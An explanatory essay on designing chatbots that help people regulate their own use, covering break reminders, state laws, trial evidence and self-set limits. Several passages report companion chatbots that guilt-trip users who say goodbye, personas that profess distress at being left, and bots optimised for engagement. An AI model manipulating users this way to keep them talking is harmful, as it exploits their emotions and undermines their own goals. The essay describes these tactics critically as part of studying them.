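# Designing chatbots that help people limit their own use

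## What it means to regulate one's own chatbot use

People use chatbots to write, study, plan and look things up, and some also use them for company, advice about their feelings or role-play with invented characters. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Some people talk to chatbots for longer, or more often, than they meant to, and how a company designs a chatbot can make it easier or harder to stop.

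Self-regulation here means keeping the amount and timing of one's chatbot use in line with goals one endorses on reflection. In *Self-Control in Cyberspace*, a review of tools for limiting phone and computer use, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2019) count good habits as self-regulation, so a woman who habitually turns her phone face-down in company is regulating herself even though she does it without thinking. They reserve "self-control" for cases that take effort, such as resisting the urge to flip the phone back over.

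Under this definition, the amount of use alone doesn't show whether someone is regulating it. A man who spends three hours a day writing an interactive story with a chatbot, and on reflection is glad he does, isn't failing to regulate his use. A student who meant to go to bed but chats for another twenty minutes is failing, if only in a small way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) illustrates the distinction with a cigarette. Giving one to a smoker who wants it now but also wants to quit serves the present desire and works against the considered one.

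Researchers who study "problematic" use apply a stricter standard. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) define it as a pattern that a person finds difficult to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. The student's twenty minutes would not qualify unless the lost sleep began to cause harm. Many lapses that designers might want to help with are therefore much too minor for a clinician to recognise as a problem.

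### Where self-regulation breaks down

Lyngs and colleagues describe lapses in self-control with a model from cognitive neuroscience. Fast, automatic processes control our habits. A slower, conscious process can override them, but only while the relevant goal is in working memory (the few things a person can hold in mind at once), and only if the override seems worth the effort. Their example is a student who opens his laptop to write an essay, checks Facebook out of habit, scrolls for far too long and regrets it. In a simplified version of the model, he could have gone wrong at any of four steps: noticing what he was doing, remembering his goal, deciding to stop, and acting on the decision. The research behind the model concerns phones, laptops and social media, so applying it to chatbots is an argument by analogy.

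People fail to notice their own use when they act out of habit. Notifications make this worse because people can reach for a phone in response to one without consciously deciding to, and a chatbot's message inviting its user back would presumably have the same effect. A visible timer helps people notice, and 72 of the 367 self-control apps and browser extensions covered by the review displayed a timer or countdown.

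People can know how late it is and still forget what they meant to do that evening, because new content takes up working memory and displaces the goal. Some tools counter this by showing the goal on the screen, for instance by replacing the Facebook newsfeed with the user's to-do list. A chatbot that ends every reply with a follow-up question does the opposite, because it gives the user something new to think about before the last thing has left their mind.

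A person's decision to stop using a chatbot depends on how worthwhile stopping seems. It seems more worthwhile when the person expects a larger reward and is more confident of managing it, and less worthwhile the longer the reward takes to arrive, so an essay due in two months is a weak reason to stop. The app Forest gives an immediate reward by growing a virtual tree for as long as the user leaves the phone alone. A companion character that professes distress when the user leaves makes stopping less appealing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) argues that the user must then give up a source of comfort and also seem to abandon someone in need.

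The remaining part of self-regulation is acting, and the simplest aid to it is a block. Of the tools, 132 block a distracting site or app entirely, and one browser extension, Focusly, makes users type a sequence of 46 arrow keys before it lets them back in. Companies can use the same kind of friction to make leaving harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) mentions platforms that allow account deletion only from a desktop browser, though its own experiments concern chatbots that respond to a goodbye by guilt-tripping the user or hinting at something more to come.

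A remedy that helps at one step may not help at another. For example, a clock does not help a person who already knows how late it is.

### How a conversation differs from a feed

A chatbot conversation, like an endless newsfeed, has no set end. When two people talk, one of them eventually gets tired or has to leave. A chatbot does neither, so the user always has to end the conversation. Knox and colleagues put the absence of natural endpoints first among the traits of AI companions that they think could cause harm, though they are writing about whole relationships more than single sessions, and they offer hypotheses rather than tests.

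A chatbot responds to what the user has just said, and its responses can affect how free the user feels. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) describe a study in which 22 adults talked over a month to Day, a companion chatbot the researchers had built. The participants could leave at any moment, but Day's persistent follow-up questions made some of them feel pushed, and when it announced a change of topic they felt that it had taken over the conversation. A sample of 22 can't show how common these reactions are, but the study does show that people who can close a chat whenever they like may still not feel entirely free.

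Politeness can also keep people from ending a conversation when they want to. Harvard Gazette's *Know why conversations either seem too short or too long?* (2021) describes research on 932 conversations between people, of which only about 2% ended when both parties wanted, partly because each hid their wishes so as not to seem rude. Some ended too soon, and strangers in the laboratory wanted, on average, almost a minute more. It is unclear whether people are as polite to chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues searched chat logs for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg", and found them in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app, so most people leave without saying goodbye. The share passed half among the longest conversations, although a long conversation also gives a word search more chances to find a match.

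Finally, a chatbot can have memory, which means it carries information about the user from one conversation to the next. A video queue also adapts to past viewing, but a chatbot with memory can ask how an exam went after the user mentioned it in an earlier conversation.

### Companion apps, general assistants and what pays for them

Companies sell two broad kinds of chatbot. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, offers a friend, partner or character for continuing emotional conversation. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, does many tasks. De Freitas puts Character.AI's active users at 28 million and Replika's at 2.5 million. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that users spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with assistants like ChatGPT.

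People also use general-purpose chatbots for company, however. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of the whole sample, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had used AI in these ways, 68% used general-purpose products and 5% used products designed for companionship. A rule that covered only companion apps would miss most of these people.

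Both kinds of product earn more when people come back. Of the six companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertising, and all except Flourish, a public benefit corporation, sold premium extras. The incentive depends on the source of revenue. With advertising, each additional session brings in money. With a flat subscription, revenue depends on renewals rather than time spent, and because each reply uses computing power, a subscriber who chats all night may cost the company money. But a subscriber who never opens the app has little reason to renew.

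General assistants have moved towards the advertising model. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. By October they ran in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Selling advertisements doesn't prove that anyone designed a particular feature to keep people talking, but sometimes there is direct evidence. Knox and colleagues note that the makers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot popular in China, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

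### Wanting and liking

People usually return to a chatbot because they enjoy it, but a company can't infer enjoyment from return visits alone. Psychologists distinguish the pleasure a person takes in an experience (liking) from the drive to seek it out (wanting), and a person can want something without liking it.

The distinction between wanting and liking comes from research on drugs and the brain chemical dopamine. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) review the theory they proposed in 1993. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in key brain regions never looked for food, yet their faces showed normal pleasure when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. People can also want something without liking it. In one experiment, cocaine users kept pressing a button for a dose so weak that they called it worthless. Robinson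 and Berridge argue that repeated drug use increases wanting in vulnerable people while liking stays level or declines. They also stress that many people who try drugs don't become addicted, and put the addiction rate among those who try heroin at 25 to 40%.

Kirk and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots, and their four-week trial found signs of the same separation when a chatbot behaved as though it sought a relationship. They asked people for ratings and intentions but did not measure dopamine, so for chatbots the distinction describes only what people report.

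Enjoying a chat is different from endorsing it. A person can enjoy a chat that breaks their resolution to limit their use, or endorse an hour of interview practice that they didn't enjoy.

### What the studies measure

No instrument reads off whether someone's use matches their considered goals. Studies rely on stand-ins.

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes per day or per session | Whether the person meant to spend them |
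| Frequency | How often someone opens the chatbot | The difference between a quick lookup and a compulsion |
| Regret | Whether someone wishes afterwards that they had stopped | Lapses nobody noticed; guilt borrowed from other people's disapproval |
| Emotional dependence | Needing the chatbot to feel well, and distress without it | Reliance that has little to do with feelings |
| Problematic use | Preoccupation, loss of control, harm to sleep or work | Small, regular lapses that do no obvious harm |

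Time spent is the easiest measure of chatbot use to log, but also the easiest to misread. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required minimum, while the heaviest user averaged 27.65. People who spent more time finished with higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. But the researchers randomised the topic and the use of text or voice, not the time spent, so people already inclined to depend on a chatbot may have used it for longer.

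In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026), frequency of use distinguished people who described themselves as dependent on chatbots from those who did not, but session length did not. The study questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general assistants. The 74 who described themselves as dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the rest typically used one several times a week. More of the dependent group also said their use had grown a lot. Purpose may matter more than either frequency or session length. Suh and colleagues followed up 114 adults after a year and found that using AI to manage feelings explained more of the link between people's early motives and later problematic use than frequency did. They measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may have had the problem all along.

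*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) lists several questionnaires adapted from psychiatric criteria for addiction or from social media scales, including the 11-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. But *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) acknowledges that "chatbot addiction" has no agreed definition and that critics see too little evidence of real impairment. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, also warn that heavy engagement isn't harmful unless it brings distress or impairment. The 318 posts they analysed, all from self-described teenagers on a Character.AI forum, do include accounts of lost sleep, falling grades and relapse.

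Scores can also be misleadingly low. The 74 young adults who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on the dependence scales. Only five of them reported using chatbots for companionship, and many described handing over homework and decisions, which a questionnaire about emotional attachment will not detect. They may also use the word "dependent" more loosely than psychologists do. Suh and colleagues left two of the original scale's items out of their problematic-use score because each overlapped with a question about dependence in the same survey. One was about anxiety and irritability when the chatbot is unavailable. The other was about trying and failing to cut down, which is about as close as any of these questionnaires comes to covering self-regulation.

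### Four views of what designers should do

One view is that a chatbot should interrupt long sessions with a reminder, because people lose track of time. Another is that users should be able to set binding limits in advance, because people give extra weight to what happens now (present bias), so in the evening they abandon the plan they made that morning. A third is that the chatbot should behave differently, above all when someone tries to leave, because its own replies are much of what keeps people there. A fourth is that adults should be left to choose, because heavy use is usually what they want and outsiders are poor judges of when it isn't.

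These views differ on which step fails most often and on whether the company, the user in advance, or the user in the moment should decide how much use is too much. They also depend on two factual questions: whether a warm persona and memory make a chatbot harder to stop using, and what happens to people when a company imposes a limit or takes a companion away without being asked.

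## The case for interrupting long sessions with reminders

A session reminder is a message that appears after a set period of use and suggests a break, which the user can dismiss. Supporters of reminders point out that people often stay too long without deciding to. For example, a student who meant to go to bed might chat for another twenty minutes without ever weighing that against sleep.

A reminder helps a person notice how long they have been chatting and recall what they planned to do instead. It also gives the conversation a stopping point, which it otherwise lacks.

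The reminder also comes at a useful time, since a resolution made in the morning does little good at night if nothing brings it back to mind. Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues note in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* that most tools for limiting phone use try to intervene when overuse is likely. One of their examples is MindPhone, which asks people about their intentions when they unlock their phones. Over 14 days, it made users more aware of what they were doing and reduced their habitual use.

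Reminders also take little time. If dismissing one takes three seconds and heeding one saves twenty minutes (1,200 seconds) of unwanted chat, a reminder saves more time than it wastes even if it works only once in every 400 appearances. This estimate leaves out the annoyance of being interrupted at a good point in a story, and the risk that people who see the same box every night learn to close it unread. But even if the true burden were ten times greater, one success in 40 would be enough.

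Finally, a reminder leaves the choice with the user, so the company doesn't have to work out whose long sessions are a problem. Someone writing an interactive story can tap a button and carry on. Mertens and colleagues argue that people can feel controlled by apps that block access, and then stop using those apps. They also point out that people often ignore an ordinary notification at the moment of temptation. A message that fills the screen until the user responds is a compromise between blocking access and sending a notification.

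### ChatGPT's break reminder

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced break reminders to ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. The example in the announcement is a small pop-up headed "Just checking in", with the question "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

OpenAI described the trigger only as "long sessions" and gave no number of minutes. It also said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear, so the threshold may change.

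The question in ChatGPT's pop-up is polite, easy to answer, and helps people notice their use, but it gives them little information. "A while" could mean forty minutes or four hours, and a person who has lost track of time would learn more from the actual figure. The pop-up also leaves users to remember what they had planned to do, which ChatGPT usually has no information about. A designer could address this by letting people enter a plan at the start of a session ("half an hour on the cover letter") and showing it to them later.

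The buttons on OpenAI's reminder favor continuing. "Keep chatting" is a clear choice to continue, but "This was helpful" could refer to the reminder or the conversation, and clicking it doesn't commit anyone to stopping. There is no button for ending the session or asking for another reminder in ten minutes. Counting clicks on "This was helpful" would show OpenAI how many people liked the message, but not how many left. The announcement includes no figures on whether the reminder shortened sessions.

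OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A break reminder need not lower that measure, because someone who stops at eleven at night and returns at eight the next morning still counts as a daily user. This partly favours reminders, since a company is more likely to keep a feature that doesn't hurt its business. But it also means that reminders don't help people whose problem is opening the app too often.

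### What New York and California require

Two American states, New York and California, have passed laws requiring companion chatbots to give periodic notices. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. Both laws set a three-hour interval, but they differ in who receives the notice and what it must contain.

| | Who receives it | When | What it must convey |
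|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's reminder (voluntary) | Users in long sessions | OpenAI gave no figure | A suggestion to take a break |
| New York's law | All users | At the start, at most once a day, and at least every three hours | The user is not communicating with a human |
| SB 243, March 2025 draft | All users | At the start and at least every three hours | The chatbot is artificial and not human |
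| SB 243 as enacted | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | Take a break; the chatbot is artificial and not human |

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) gives the full text of New York's requirement, which is one sentence long. The requirement prescribes no exact words and does not mention a break. Even so, the governor's office presented the notice as a way to limit long sessions. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, which reproduces the official announcement, lists the requirement under "Interrupt extended use". A company can therefore comply without suggesting that users stop.

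California's law requires chatbots to suggest a break, but only to minors. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the enacted text of SB 243, requires a company to show the three-hour notice by default to any user it knows is a minor. The company must notify adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake the chatbot for a human, and that notice need not mention a break. The law doesn't require companies to verify users' ages, as the marketing trade publication PPC Land pointed out, so a teenager who gives a false birth date may never see the reminder.

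SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as any system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general assistant with memory could well qualify, which matters because most people who use AI for company use general-purpose products.

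An earlier draft of the bill, dated 28 March 2025, went further than reminders. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025), the draft would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging people to use them more or reply more often, and from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics supported this clause, arguing that other digital products had long used variable rewards to keep people engaged at the expense of their mental health.

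The enacted law left out both prohibitions and a requirement for regular outside audits. Amendments added the suggestion to take a break and removed the periodic notice for adults. As a result, a companion chatbot in California could remind a 15-year-old every three hours to take a break, and SB 243 would not stop it from urging the same teenager to stay just before and after each reminder.

California has since moved beyond reminders for children. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a second law by the same senator, Steve Padilla, with OpenAI's support. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law will impose time limits on minors' use of chatbots. It also deletes some of the old law's provisions, according to the legislature's summary in *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2026). When the bill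 was in committee that spring, Padilla's office said in *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* that it aimed to address the risk of prolonged chatbot use by children, so he evidently did not think a notice every three hours was enough for them.

### When a reminder should appear

A reminder can only help if it appears during the use that someone regrets. Suppose a timer goes off after two hours of continuous use, the interval China chose for its compulsory reminder. Someone who chats from eight until ten in the evening gets the reminder at ten. Someone who chats for twenty minutes six times a day also spends two hours chatting but never gets it, because the timer restarts with each session.

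Designers have at least two alternatives. They can base reminders on total use for the day, or show one for any use after a set hour. The table compares the three triggers and adds a third person, a student who opens the chatbot at eleven at night.

| Pattern of use | Two hours without a break | Two hours in a day | Any use from 11 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sitting, 8 to 10 p.m. | Reminder at 10 | Reminder at 10 | No reminder |
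| Six 20-minute sittings, the last ending at 9 p.m. | No reminder | Reminder at 9 | No reminder |
| One 20-minute sitting from 11 p.m. | No reminder | No reminder | Reminder at 11 |

A continuous-use timer suits people who become absorbed and lose track of time. Its main fault is that it ignores how often people use the chatbot. Among young Americans, frequency of use was associated with self-described dependence, but session length was not. Shortening the interval only partly helps. A 15-minute timer would go off in every row of the table, but it would interrupt the two-hour sitting eight times, even if the person was enjoying all of it.

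A daily total catches scattered use, but often too late. In the second row, the reminder arrives as the last sitting ends. A daily total also counts an hour of interview practice the same as an hour of idle chat, and it misses anyone who divides their time between two chatbots. The time-of-day trigger is the only one of the three that helps the student, whose lapse lasts just twenty minutes. It depends on knowing when the student means to sleep, so it makes sense only if users choose the hour themselves.

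Even the continuous timer is hard to define. PPC Land noted that SB 243 leaves open whether closing and reopening the app, or a brief interruption, restarts the three hours. Conversations with chatbots often have gaps, such as when someone asks for a recipe, cooks for forty minutes and comes back with a question about the sauce. If every gap restarts the timer, almost nobody will reach three hours, and if no gap does, the timer in effect measures a daily total.

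Three hours is also very long compared with ordinary use. Even the heaviest user in the four-week ChatGPT trial averaged less than half an hour a day, so few participants, if any, would have seen a three-hour notice. The interval makes more sense for companion chatbots, which people reportedly use for much longer, but someone who stays up half an hour late chatting would still get no reminder.

### What trials of reminders have found

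The best evidence on reminders comes from social media, so applying it to chatbots is again an argument by analogy. Mertens and colleagues tested Wellspent, an iPhone app that covers the screen with a reminder when someone has used a social media app for longer than they had chosen to, then lets them leave or continue. In May and June 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 70 adults, mostly students and young professionals in Germany, to use Wellspent or to use their phones as usual. The first week was a baseline. The Wellspent group had to use Wellspent in the second week and could choose whether to keep it in the third.

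Wellspent combines all three kinds of trigger. Users set a limit on continuous use (for example, ten minutes) and a daily limit, and they can mark "danger zones" such as the hour before bed, when the reminders become more prominent. They also choose the tone of the message and an activity to do instead, such as reading. The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show which trigger caused the effect.

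People in the Wellspent group cut their time on the app they found most problematic, usually Instagram, from an average of 77 minutes a day to 46. The control group's average rose from 59 minutes to 63. Mertens and colleagues estimated that Wellspent reduced use by about 29 minutes a day, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 43. That is a large change for a message that anyone can dismiss. In the third week, when participants no longer had to use Wellspent, 25 members of the group kept using it.

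The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Only 45 people supplied the screen-time figures, though the researchers had aimed to recruit 108. The Wellspent group started with 18 minutes more daily screen time than the control group, so some of its fall may have been a return to normal. One of the researchers worked for the company that makes Wellspent. The participants had volunteered for a study of an app that limits social media use, so many probably wanted to cut down already.

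The groups showed no statistically significant difference on the trial's main outcome, a questionnaire on problematic social media use. Participants' confidence that they could regulate their social media use rose equally in both groups. The Wellspent group rated their smartphone use as less of a problem, but this was a single question that the researchers had not registered in advance. The trial therefore gives better evidence that reminders reduce the time people spend than that they make people feel in control.

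Wellspent also interrupted people far more often than any feature a chatbot company has announced. It issued 19,522 reminders in the second week, or about 80 per person per day, though a software fault that made some reminders reappear after dismissal may have inflated the number. People heeded 33% of them, meaning that they did not dismiss the message and carry on within a minute. Some of those people were presumably about to stop anyway, so fewer than a third of the reminders would have changed what someone did.

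TikTok tested a default setting that showed teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported the results for NPR in *States probed TikTok for years*, after faulty redactions in a lawsuit filed by Kentucky's attorney general let journalists copy the hidden passages. With the prompt, teenagers' average use fell by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. The average teenager therefore still spent about 47 minutes a day on TikTok after the prompt was due.

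The lawsuit also gives reasons to doubt that TikTok tried very hard. According to the internal documents, the company judged the prompt partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust, and one project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* also reports an allegation that TikTok planned to revisit the design if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. A TikTok spokesman replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. TikTok's opponents in court made the figures public without a sample size, but TikTok had little motive to understate the effect of its own safety feature in private.

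The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different reminders on different people. The adults in the German trial chose the app they wanted to use less, set their own limits and saw reminders many times a day. The teenagers received one standard prompt that a company had switched on for them. Age may matter too. According to an internal TikTok document, minors, unlike young adults, lack the mental control to manage their screen time. If that is right, California's reminder went to the people least able to act on it. We can't tell from two studies that differ in so many ways which difference matters most. But the reminders in ChatGPT and in the two state laws are much more like TikTok's prompt than like Wellspent, because they appear rarely and the company or the legislature decides when, so their effect on total time is most likely small.

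Supporters can reply that total time is the wrong measure of whether reminders work. Most teenagers who dismissed the prompt may have been happy to keep watching, and an average over all of them would hide a real benefit to the few who wanted to stop. Someone who reads a reminder, thinks about it and decides to go on has regulated their use just as well as someone who stops. This objection is fair, and a better experiment would show the reminder to a random half of users and ask everyone the next day whether they wished they had stopped sooner. Neither Mertens and colleagues nor TikTok, as far as the reported documents show, measured regret this way.

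Some participants in the Wellspent trial had opposite complaints. One found the constant reminders annoying when enjoying social media in moderation, and solved the problem by changing the interval to allow longer sessions. Others wanted more friction, such as a code lock once they passed their limit. A message they could dismiss was too weak for them, however well it was timed.

### "Take a break" and "this is not a human"

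Break reminders and "not a human" notices are based on different assumptions about the user, although lawmakers have treated them as versions of the same thing. The assumption behind break reminders is that the user has lost track of time or of a plan, while the assumption behind the notices is that the user has become too attached because they have forgotten, or stopped keeping in mind, what the chatbot is.

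Alex Bores, a New York lawmaker, explained the reasoning for reminders during long conversations in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025). He said that people know they are talking to an AI but begin to treat it as human and react to it emotionally. He thinks a reminder can bring what they know back to mind and interrupt that process before an attachment forms.

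In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that the evidence doesn't support the idea that reminding people a chatbot isn't human will prevent attachment. Several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know their companions aren't human. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their argument.

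The two researchers also argue that reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could make matters worse. Many people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or gossip about them, and confiding in someone tends to increase closeness. A reminder might therefore encourage the attachment it is meant to prevent. It might also hurt users who draw comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it is artificial, and telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human may leave them feeling more alone. At the extreme, the researchers worry about users who think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot, a wish that one young person expressed in a final message before dying.

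The first part of this argument is the best supported. If people who know that a chatbot is artificial still become attached, then ignorance can't be the main cause of their attachment. The claim about confiding is weaker. People who already know that the chatbot is artificial learn nothing from the notice, so it could make them confide more only by reminding them of the fact. Bores relies on the same mechanism but expects the opposite result. The warning about distress is plausible, but it is also a prediction. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research into the effects of such notices and into when to send or withhold them.

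Some of their criticism is aimed at a harsher message than New York's law requires. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo said that the notice must tell users that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". Those words come from an earlier bill, published by the New York State Senate, which would have required them in bold capitals of at least 16-point type. The enacted section requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, so companies have some freedom to word the notice gently to avoid distressing people.

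Bores spoke in May 2025, nine months before the critics published, so his remarks explain the law but don't answer their objection. A defender of the law could still reasonably reply that many people who open a companion app are not isolated or in distress, and that some, especially children, may be less clear than the adults in the studies about what a chatbot is. For them, a plain statement at the start of a conversation does little harm and might prevent a misunderstanding. New York's law requires such a statement, but no more than once a day. The critics' objection is much stronger against repeating the statement every three hours to someone who has come for comfort.

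The disagreement is sharper over which conversations should trigger the notice. Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, suggest that lawmakers consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, because attachment forms there. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the notice is most likely to do harm in those conversations and may be safer in less intense ones. Frei and Sparzynski acknowledge that knowing a chatbot is artificial can increase trust and self-disclosure, particularly among socially anxious people. No experiment has yet tested which proposal is right, so a designer who follows either one is guessing.

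This dispute mostly doesn't apply to a suggestion to take a break, because the suggestion isn't about the relationship. It could still seem cold to a person in distress, and a company would be wise to withhold it when someone has just mentioned wanting to die and needs help from a person. Otherwise, there is a good case for separating the two messages, with the "not a human" notice at the start of a conversation and the break suggestion later. SB 243 put both into one notice for minors, so if researchers found that teenagers chatted less or felt worse after seeing it, they could not tell which message was responsible.

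## The case for limits that users set for themselves

Supporters of self-set limits think the middle of a chat is the wrong time to decide whether to stop. A session reminder leaves the decision until then, which may be midnight. Someone who sets a limit at noon can consider how tired they will be the next day without a half-finished conversation on the screen.

Users can limit themselves with a commitment device, a restriction they set in advance that makes a later choice harder or impossible. It can be strict, such as a daily cap that the user can't lift until morning, or mild, such as a five-minute wait before the chatbot will continue. In both cases the user decides how much is too much, so the company doesn't have to guess.

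### Why people abandon their own plans

Economists often describe present bias with the beta-delta model, which David Laibson set out in 1997. Delta is an ordinary discount that grows with each period of delay. Beta is an extra discount on everything that isn't happening now. If u stands for how good or bad each period is, a person deciding today values a course of action at

u(now) + beta × [delta × u(next period) + delta² × u(the period after) + …]

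A person with a beta of 1 has no present bias. The further beta falls below 1, the less weight the person gives the future relative to the present.

Suppose that an hour of late-night chat is worth 10 to someone while it lasts and costs them 15 tomorrow, because they will be tired and work badly. Let beta be 0.6 and delta be 1, so that present bias is the only discount. The person's valuation depends on when they make it:

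- At midnight: 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, so they continue.
- At noon: 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3, so they would rather not.

The chat is no more enjoyable at midnight than the person expected at noon, and they have learned nothing new about tomorrow. But the pleasure is now immediate, while the downside is still hours away. A reminder may not help, because the person remembers the morning but counts its downside as 9 instead of 15.

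A limit holds if overriding it carries an immediate penalty greater than 1. The person will discount a later penalty too, so a fine that arrives tomorrow would have to be larger than 1.67 (0.6 × 1.67 is about 1).

A delay can also work by making the chat no longer immediate. A person who must wait twenty minutes before continuing weighs the choice roughly as they did at noon, so the value of continuing falls from 1 to −3. This only works if temptation fades quickly. If someone still feels the full pull of the conversation twenty minutes later, the wait just annoys them.

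The strictest limit isn't always the best. Suppose the hour's value varies from night to night while its harm stays at 15. At midnight the person will override the limit whenever the hour is worth more than 9 plus the effort of overriding, but on reflection they would endorse only hours worth more than 15. Setting that effort at 6 would therefore stop every hour they would regret and allow every hour they would endorse, if we ignore the nuisance of the override itself. Requiring less effort lets some regrettable hours through, while a limit that nobody can override also blocks the conversation on the rare night when it is worth 20. Designers face the same trade-off even though people don't know their own numbers this precisely.

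### Why some people never set a limit

The example assumes that the person at noon knows what will happen at midnight. Economists call people who foresee their own present bias "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive". A sophisticated person gains 3 by preventing the late hour, so they will set a limit if the effort of setting it is less than 3.

A naive person expects to give tomorrow its full weight at midnight. They predict that continuing will be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so they expect to stop without help. A limit seems useless to them, so they won't spend even thirty seconds in a settings menu to set one. At midnight, continuing turns out to be worth 1 to them, and they carry on. They can blame an unusually good conversation and make the same prediction the next day.

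Even slightly underestimating their own bias can leave someone without an effective limit. Someone who admits to some bias, but thinks their beta is 0.7, predicts a pull of 10 − 10.5 = −0.5 and sets no limit either. Someone who thinks it is 0.65 predicts a pull of 0.25 and sees the need for a limit, but might choose one with a penalty of only 0.5 for overriding it, which won't hold when the real pull is 1.

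A serious weakness of relying on users to set their own limits is that a company can't tell from the settings why someone hasn't set one. They may be happy with their use, or they may wrongly expect to stop early tonight.

### What happened when people could set their own limits

The best evidence on self-set limits comes from research on phone use. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 with advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded screen time. The researchers randomly gave about 60% of them a feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app.

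Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Phone Dashboard warned people five minutes and one minute before their time ran out, then closed the app. A second random assignment determined whether people could extend their time at once, after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes, or not at all.

The feature was optional and the researchers didn't pay anyone to use it, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained their use and kept those limits through the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the control group on six tempting apps, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. The effect shrank only slightly over that time, so novelty probably doesn't explain it.

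People were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. The sum is small, but someone who expected to stop without help would have had no reason to pay. The researchers paid participants to keep Phone Dashboard installed, but participants could permanently switch off the limits without removing the app, and only about 4% did.

The trial also found signs of naivety. The researchers told people in the control group how much they had used the six apps lately, then offered a reward for predicting their use over the next three weeks. On average, they still underestimated it by about six minutes a day, or 4%. The error was small, so people in this sample more often lacked a way to limit their use than failed to foresee it. The sample was unusual, though, because everyone in it was willing to keep a tracking app installed for three months.

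The 22-minute figure may also overstate what an ordinary settings menu would achieve. The surveys guided people through choosing limits that matched their own ideal use, and 89% of the trial group set one. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have done less. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), points out that most major platforms and devices already have such tools, but people rarely use them, partly because companies bury them in menus. It suggests that companies could regularly prompt people to consider limits, or start them with a default limit that they can change or turn off.

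Self-set limits allow for the wide variation between people. Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the trial and estimated that self-control problems accounted for 31% of time on the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. A single cap for everyone would annoy the first group and might be too loose for the second.

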